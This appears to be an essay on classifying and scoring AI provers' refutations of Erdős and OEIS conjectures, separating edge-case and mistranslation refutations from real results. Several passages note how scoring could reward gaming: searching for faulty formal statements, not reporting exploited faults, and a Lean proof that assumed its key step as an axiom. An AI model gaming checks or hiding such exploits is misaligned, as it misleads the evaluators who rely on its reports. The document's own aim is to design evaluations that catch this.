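An amended claim that fails the test may still be true. The prover can check the amended statement immediately and may find another edge case within minutes. A few rounds take little effort, but each new condition needs its own justification. Otherwise the process only builds up a list of exceptions, as Lakatos described.

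### The value of an edge-case refutation

Feng and colleagues call the 50 correct solutions that missed Erdős's question "technically valid but mathematically vacuous". This is fair for the trivial ones, but too harsh as a description of all 50. In the same paper, they describe Aletheia's answer to problem 75 as a correct solution to a non-trivial problem. Its fault is that it doesn't address the question Erdős meant to ask.

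Even the trivial solutions can help whoever maintains the list. Feng and colleagues plan to propose revised statements for the problems behind the 50 solutions. Alexeev's runs with Aristotle exposed the missing hypothesis in problem 56 and drew attention to the easy version of problem 124, which people had apparently overlooked since 1997. A participant in the discussion of problem 124 said that Aristotle had undeniably done one useful thing by narrowing the list to "a greater density of interesting problems".

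However, somebody has to work out what went wrong. This takes seconds for a failure at n = 1, but Feng and colleagues found that some of the flawed or misread statements took considerable effort to diagnose. If a prover produces hundreds of such results without diagnosing them, the maintainers could easily lose more time than they gain.

An edge case causes the least trouble when it is found before the conjecture is public. Gowers quotes Ryan O'Donnell's textbook on Boolean functions, which take a string of bits and return a single bit. O'Donnell recommends testing any conjecture about them on a handful of standard examples, including "dictators", which copy one of their input bits. A prover can check a conjecture about whole numbers in the same way, while the author can still add a condition and nobody has claimed a solution.

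## How reviewers should classify a checked refutation

Adamczewski's OEIS benchmark counts one conjecture as disproved because its Lean translation fails at n = 0. Erdős problem 1 is also disproved, because the claim fails for every positive constant at arbitrarily large n. "Disproved" is accurate for both formal statements, but the refutation at n = 0 does not settle the OEIS conjecture. Adamczewski told the SeqFan list that Michael De Vlieger had begun recording some of the benchmark's results in the OEIS entries, where a reader may see the verdict without opening the Lean file.

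### Verdicts on solutions in prose

Feng and colleagues graded Aletheia's answers as fundamentally flawed, technically correct or meaningfully correct. An answer is meaningfully correct if it is also correct for the question Erdős intended. These grades separate an argument's validity from its relevance, which a proof checker cannot do, but they don't record why an answer missed the intended question. An answer in which Aletheia confused two kinds of convolution gets the same grade as its solution to problem 75, where Erdős had left out a condition, even though only problem 75 needs to be restated.

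Feng and colleagues give each meaningfully correct answer a second label for novelty: autonomous resolution, partial solution, independent rediscovery of a published argument, or a case where Aletheia found that the literature already contained a solution.

Terence Tao started a community wiki to track AI contributions to the Erdős problems. In January 2026, Tao described the results so far as a spectrum:

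1. Short autonomous solutions that largely follow a standard technique
2. AI modifications of existing solutions
3. Collaborations in which AI supplied crucial calculations or key steps
4. Difficult papers written mostly by traditional means, with AI used for secondary tasks such as code or references

Tao added that people had found very similar results in the existing literature for many of the autonomous solutions. The spectrum helps assign credit, but a reviewer could place a refutation on it without noticing that the refutation disproves the wrong statement.

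First Proof is a project that tests AI systems on research problems whose solutions mathematicians have not yet published. For its second batch, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, recruited 30 referees to grade 39 solutions to ten problems. The referees could choose from four grades:

| Grade | Meaning | Passes? |
|---|---|---|
| Essentially flawless | Any disagreement is about style | Yes |
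| Minor revisions | A few errors, readily corrected | Yes |
| Major revisions | A flaw that takes significant work to address | No |
| Reject | A strategy that is not clearly salvageable | No |

These grades measure how much work it would take to repair the argument. In a refutation at n = 1, the argument is fine but the question needs repair, so a referee would have to choose between "essentially flawless" and a rejection on grounds that aren't in the scale. This should rarely happen in First Proof. Each contributor had to supply a complete proof, which another expert checked, so a careless statement would probably have been caught early.

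Referee grades are also partly subjective. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) describes a test set built from the same 39 solutions, excluding those from one error-prone system. The set includes a solution only if every referee asked for major revisions or every referee called it essentially flawless. Of about 30 solutions, 16 met this standard.

A pass can also cover only part of a problem. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) counts ten passes for a system called Ansatz on the second batch, but one of them is for a partial characterization.

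For the BrokenArXiv benchmark, Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026, *Beyond Benchmarks*) ask models to prove claims that recent papers have refuted. A judge model classifies each response as a claimed proof, an acknowledged limitation, a rejection or a modified statement. In Lean, Comparator prevents the solver from modifying the statement, but it doesn't stop the formalizer from changing it beforehand.

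### The labels on erdosproblems.com

The labels on Bloom's site, Erdős Problems, partly reflect the logical form of a problem. "Open" there means that no finite computation can resolve it. Willems, in *Erdős problems in the AI era*, counted the labels as of 17 October 2026:

| Label | Meaning | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| Open | No finite computation can resolve it | 593 |
| Falsifiable | Open, but a finite counterexample could disprove it | 25 |
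| Verifiable | Open, but a finite example could prove it | 7 |
| Decidable | Resolved up to a finite check | 8 |
| Three labels about set theory | The usual axioms cannot prove it, cannot disprove it, or can do neither | 12 |
| Proved | Solved in the affirmative | 336 |
| Disproved | Solved in the negative | 139 |
| Solved | Resolved in some other way | 101 |

The label "decidable" fits problem 848, since Sawhney's theorem leaves only a finite range to check. People disagree about whether such a problem counts as solved. In *Open Erdös Problems Milestone*, Huschenbeth (2026) asked which labels a list of open problems should include. Bloom commented that when a problem counts as solved is "somewhat of a matter of taste", for instance when someone has proved a claim for all large integers and only a finite computation remains. Huschenbeth noted that the site colours problem 580 as open although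 its label is "decidable", perhaps because the computation is far too large to carry out.

No label covers the reverse situation, in which a finite exception has refuted the universal claim and the eventual claim is still open. Problem 364 is the conjecture that three consecutive numbers are never all powerful. Finding one such triple would change the label to "disproved", although there might be no others. The entry's text could explain this, and Bloom describes the label as only ever a summary of that text, but charts and counts based on the labels leave out the explanation. Willems lists 97 disproved problems with a disproof in Lean, but the labels don't show how many of those disproofs leave an asymptotic claim open.

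### Pass or fail, and McNeil's third category

Lean benchmarks usually record only whether the checker accepted a proof of the statement or its negation. This can give odd scores for problems with more than two possible answers. The Hadwiger–Nelson problem is to find the smallest number of colours needed to colour the plane so that no two points at distance 1 have the same colour. The answer is known to be 5, 6 or 7. Adamczewski and Bloom replaced the question with three conjectures, one for each number, to fit the prove-or-disprove format. A model that proved the answer to be 6 could complete all three tasks, because the other two conjectures would be false. Only ruling out 5 would complete one task but leave the problem open.

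In the SeqFan discussion of Adamczewski's results, D. S. McNeil, who had found the disproof at n = 0 and the model's warning about it, proposed a third category besides "proved" and "disproved". It would cover cases where the system recognizes "on its own that things have gone off the rails".

The proposal would require almost no extra work, since the warning already existed, and it would have kept this result out of the count of disproved conjectures. But it works only if the model's output flags the fault, which it did not do for sequence A379240, where Karttunen recognized the error. A single extra category would also group translation errors with accurate refutations at n = 1, although the maintainers need to respond to the two differently.

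In Adamczewski's setup, the model that wrote the warning was not the one being scored. If a prover lost credit for reporting that its own solution exploited a fault, developers would have a reason to train it not to report this. It is safer to have a different model write the warnings, or to give the prover credit for them.

### Six questions in order

Jenne and colleagues recommend evaluating a solution on its correctness, fidelity to the intended statement, relationship to the literature and mathematical contribution. These criteria are broader than those of the other schemes, but they don't cover which version of a claim a refutation disproves. The following procedure, which is an original synthesis rather than an established standard, adds that question.

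1. Does the certificate check?
2. Does the formal statement match the published one?
3. Does the published statement match the intended question?
4. Which claim falls: universal, eventual, growth rate or density?
5. Does the argument survive the smallest repair?
6. Is the result new, and does it matter?

A reviewer should first check the certificate by running Comparator against the evaluator's own file and listing the axioms, since this takes little human time. The claimed solution of problem 647 in January 2026 would have failed this check because its Lean file assumed the crucial step as an axiom.

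The reviewer compares the formal statement in Lean with the published wording, including every definition it relies on and what happens at zero. If the two don't match, the refutation may still be useful, so the reviewer should check whether its argument works against the corrected statement. For example, the faulty version of problem 56 had no condition relating N to k. A refutation of it that used Ahlswede and Khachatrian's counterexample at k = 212 would also refute the correct version, but one that used N = k = 2 would not.

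To identify the intended question, a reviewer should consult Erdős's papers as well as the site, because there may be more than one published statement. Bloom explains in the site's FAQ that Erdős's wording was often hard to understand and that the site sometimes uses a clearer version, and asks readers to report any accidental change in content.

Evidence that the author meant something else should come from outside the refutation, such as another paper, a coauthor or a convention in the field. An embarrassing counterexample isn't enough. A reviewer can also make the opposite mistake and reject a sound proof because of an edge case that the conjecture's authors probably hadn't meant to include. Jenne and colleagues watched for this, among other things, when they looked over their model's reviews.

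Which claim an argument refutes usually depends on how many counterexamples it gives and how common they are. To refute a growth claim with an unspecified constant, the argument has to rule out every constant.

Lean can do part of this work. For a conjecture that P(n) holds for every n ≥ 1, there are three negations to attempt:

```
¬ ∀ n ≥ 1, P n
¬ ∀ᶠ n in atTop, P n
¬ Tendsto (fun x : ℕ ↦ (failures P x : ℝ) / x) atTop (𝓝 0)
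```

Here `failures P x` is an invented name for the number of n from 1 to x where P fails. Each line implies the one above it. The exception 800,322,180 to Sun's conjecture about squares and binomial coefficients proves only the first kind of negation. Haselgrove's argument against Pólya's conjecture also proves the second kind, and the remainder argument about sums of three cubes proves all three.

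An evaluator could write such companion statements before any model runs and use the checker to determine which ones a solution refutes. The eventual version would also avoid many translation errors, since a forgotten zero or a truncated subtraction usually affects only small n. Someone still has to choose the right companion statement. If a conjecture has several variables, it may not be obvious which should be large, and for a growth claim the natural companion may have a weaker constant.

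**The smallest repair.** The repair test is useful even when the fourth question has a clear answer, because the natural amendment may not involve large n. Beeley's infinite family shows that Conjecture 194 fails for arbitrarily large graphs, but the conjecture could still hold for graphs that no single vertex disconnects. The reviewer should try the obvious amendments and list them, so that later readers can see which ones were missed.

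**Novelty and importance** come last because they take the most expert time. A proof checker can't determine whether a solution is already in the literature, which Feng and colleagues found harder than verifying the solution. They mention that Marshall Hall published a counterexample to the $1,000 problem on Sidon sets in 1947, decades before Erdős posed the problem. They also found an answer to problem 1089 in an offhand remark in a 1981 paper, whose authors seemed unaware that they had solved an Erdős problem.

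### Classes and examples

The first five questions lead to five classes:

- *Invalid certificate*: the checker rejects the proof, or the proof depends on an axiom that the rules don't permit.
- *Faulty formal statement*: the certificate is valid, but the argument fails once somebody corrects the translation.
- *Intended question missed*: the argument refutes the published wording, but independent evidence shows that the author meant something else.
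- *Refuted as written, weaker claim open*: the author meant the claim that falls, but a natural weaker version survives. The reviewer names that version, as in "refuted as written, eventual claim open".
- *Asymptotic claim refuted*: the argument disproves the weakest claim about large n that the author wanted to know about.

The last question doesn't change the class. A refutation can be correct, relevant and seventy years old.

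| Refutation | Class | What it leaves unanswered |
|---|---|---|
| OEIS conjecture that a(n) exists, at n = 0 | Faulty formal statement | The whole conjecture |
| 1961 wording of problem 488, by Cambie | Intended question missed | The 1966 version, with "divides" |
| Sun's conjecture on squares and binomial coefficients, at 800,322,180 | Refuted as written, eventual claim open | Whether every sufficiently large integer is such a sum |
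| The bound N ≥ 2ⁿ⁻¹ for distinct subset sums, by {3, 5, 6, 7} | Refuted as written, growth claim open (until 2026) | Whether a smaller positive constant works |
| Problem 1, by GPT-6 Astra | Asymptotic claim refuted | How fast N/2ⁿ can tend to 0 |
| Problem 741(i), with natural density | Disputed | The version with lower density |

The choice between the last two classes depends on what the author wanted to know, as the sharp bound on distinct subset sums illustrates. Repeated doubling of {3, 5, 6, 7} refutes the bound for every n ≥ 4, so the claim that it holds for all sufficiently large n is also false. But Erdős asked about an unspecified constant, and that question remained open for decades.

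Reviewers could reasonably disagree about problem 741(i), which asks about splitting a set whose sums have positive density. Tsoukalas and colleagues' agent disproved the claim for natural density and proved it for upper density. Adamczewski and Bloom report that the lower density version is still open, although the site marks the problem as solved. A reviewer who takes "density" to mean natural density, its most common meaning, would classify the disproof as "asymptotic claim refuted". Another might follow the site's current wording, which specifies upper density, and conclude that the disproof did not address the intended question. A third might say that nobody knows what Erdős meant and treat the problem as open.

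More discussion may not settle this, because the disagreement is about Erdős's intention, not the mathematics. The best solution is to list a separate status for each reading: disproved for natural density, proved for upper density and open for lower density. Willems counts 11 problems in the database with ambiguous statements, and the same approach would work for them.

### What to record

A reviewer's record should contain enough for somebody else to reach a different verdict without repeating the work. For Sun's conjecture, it could look like this:

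| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Published statement | Every integer above 1 is the sum of two squares and two binomial coefficients of the form (2c + 1 choose c) |
| Formal statement | The exact Lean code, with its version and the version of Mathlib |
| Certificate | The proof file, the checker used and the axioms |
| Exceptions found | 800,322,180 |
| Claim refuted | Universal |
| Claim left open | Every sufficiently large integer is such a sum |
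| Repairs tried | Restricting the claim to large integers, after which the argument no longer works |
| Evidence of intent | The wording covers every integer above 1, and nothing suggests a narrower claim |

The two statements belong side by side because later readers may compare them more carefully than the first reviewer did.

*ProofLoom* (2026), which evaluates systems that translate research papers on optimization into Lean, provides a precedent. Two Lean experts wrote its seven-point rubric. A wrong target conclusion limits the rating to 3, and assuming a central step of the proof limits it to 5. A system that discovers an error in the source can still get full marks, but only if it records the original claim, the defect, the corrected claim and how the two claims are related, and proves the corrected claim completely. Most edge-case refutations would not get full marks, because they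 only establish the defect.

### How benchmarks should score each class

There is a good case for scoring only the fixed formal statement. Every model faces the same statement, the checker applies the same rule to each solution, and nobody can change the rule after seeing who succeeded. This approach also takes less human effort. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that First Proof's manual grading has to be repeated for every new system. Experts have to review a formal statement too, but their review benefits every model that later attempts the problem.

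However, readers can easily mistake the score for the number of conjectures resolved, although faulty statements can account for a large share of a weak model's successes. A refutation at n = 0 also counts as much as the disproof of problem 1. Training models to maximize such a score would reward them for searching for faulty statements.

Pass-or-fail scoring can also give too little credit. Adamczewski and Bloom give the example of a proof that one of their conjectures would imply the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem. Many mathematicians would accept such a proof as a final answer on their conjecture, but it receives no credit in the benchmark.

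Benchmarks can avoid most of this by publishing two scores. The first counts the fixed formal statements that a model settled. The second counts only results that have passed human review:

| Class | Fixed score | Reviewed score | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid certificate | 0 | 0 | None |
| Faulty formal statement | 1 | Remove the task for every model | Correct the statement and run the models again |
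| Intended question missed | 1 | Remove the task for every model | Add the intended question as a new task |
| Refuted as written, weaker claim open | 1 | 1, listed separately | Add the weaker claim as a new task |
| Asymptotic claim refuted | 1 | 1 | None |

When the evaluator supplied the faulty statement, removing the task is fairer than giving zero, because the model did what it was asked. A model that misread a clear question in prose should get zero. Aletheia's misreadings fall between these two cases, since nobody had given it the site's conventions.

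Removing only the faulty statements that models expose would bias the reviewed score downwards. The best model in Adamczewski's benchmark settled 147 of 492 OEIS conjectures, or 29.9 percent. Suppose ten of those 147 had faulty statements. Removing them lowers the score to 137 out of 482, or 28.4 percent. If another 20 statements among the unsettled conjectures are also faulty, removing those too raises the score to 29.7 percent. Evaluators should therefore also audit a random sample of the unsettled statements.

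A refutation of the statement as written deserves full credit even if the statement fails at n = 1, provided that the author meant to include n = 1. Listing these results separately lets readers decide how much weight to give them. Evaluators could instead deduct points for edge cases, since people have to spend time reading them. According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), First Proof's third batch, released in October 2026, similarly makes the burden of reading an incorrect proof part of the evaluation. But a prover that correctly refutes the statement it was given has made no mistake, so a deduction would be hard to justify.

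Epoch AI, the research organization behind several of these benchmarks, already uses a two-stage procedure for a related collection. If a verifier program accepts a solution, the problem's page records this immediately, but the headline chart changes only after a mathematician has confirmed the solution (*About FrontierMath*, 2026).

The extra work is manageable because reviewers only have to classify the results that pass the checker, plus the sample of unsolved statements. Adamczewski's experiments had settled 160 of the 492 OEIS conjectures by late August 2026. Reviewing them at half an hour each would take 80 hours. FrontierMath Erdős would need fewer but harder reviews. Epoch AI (2026) lists 17 of its 68 problems as solved since August, counting solutions by anyone. An evaluator who can't do the review should publish the fixed score alone and call it "formal statements settled" rather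 than "conjectures resolved".
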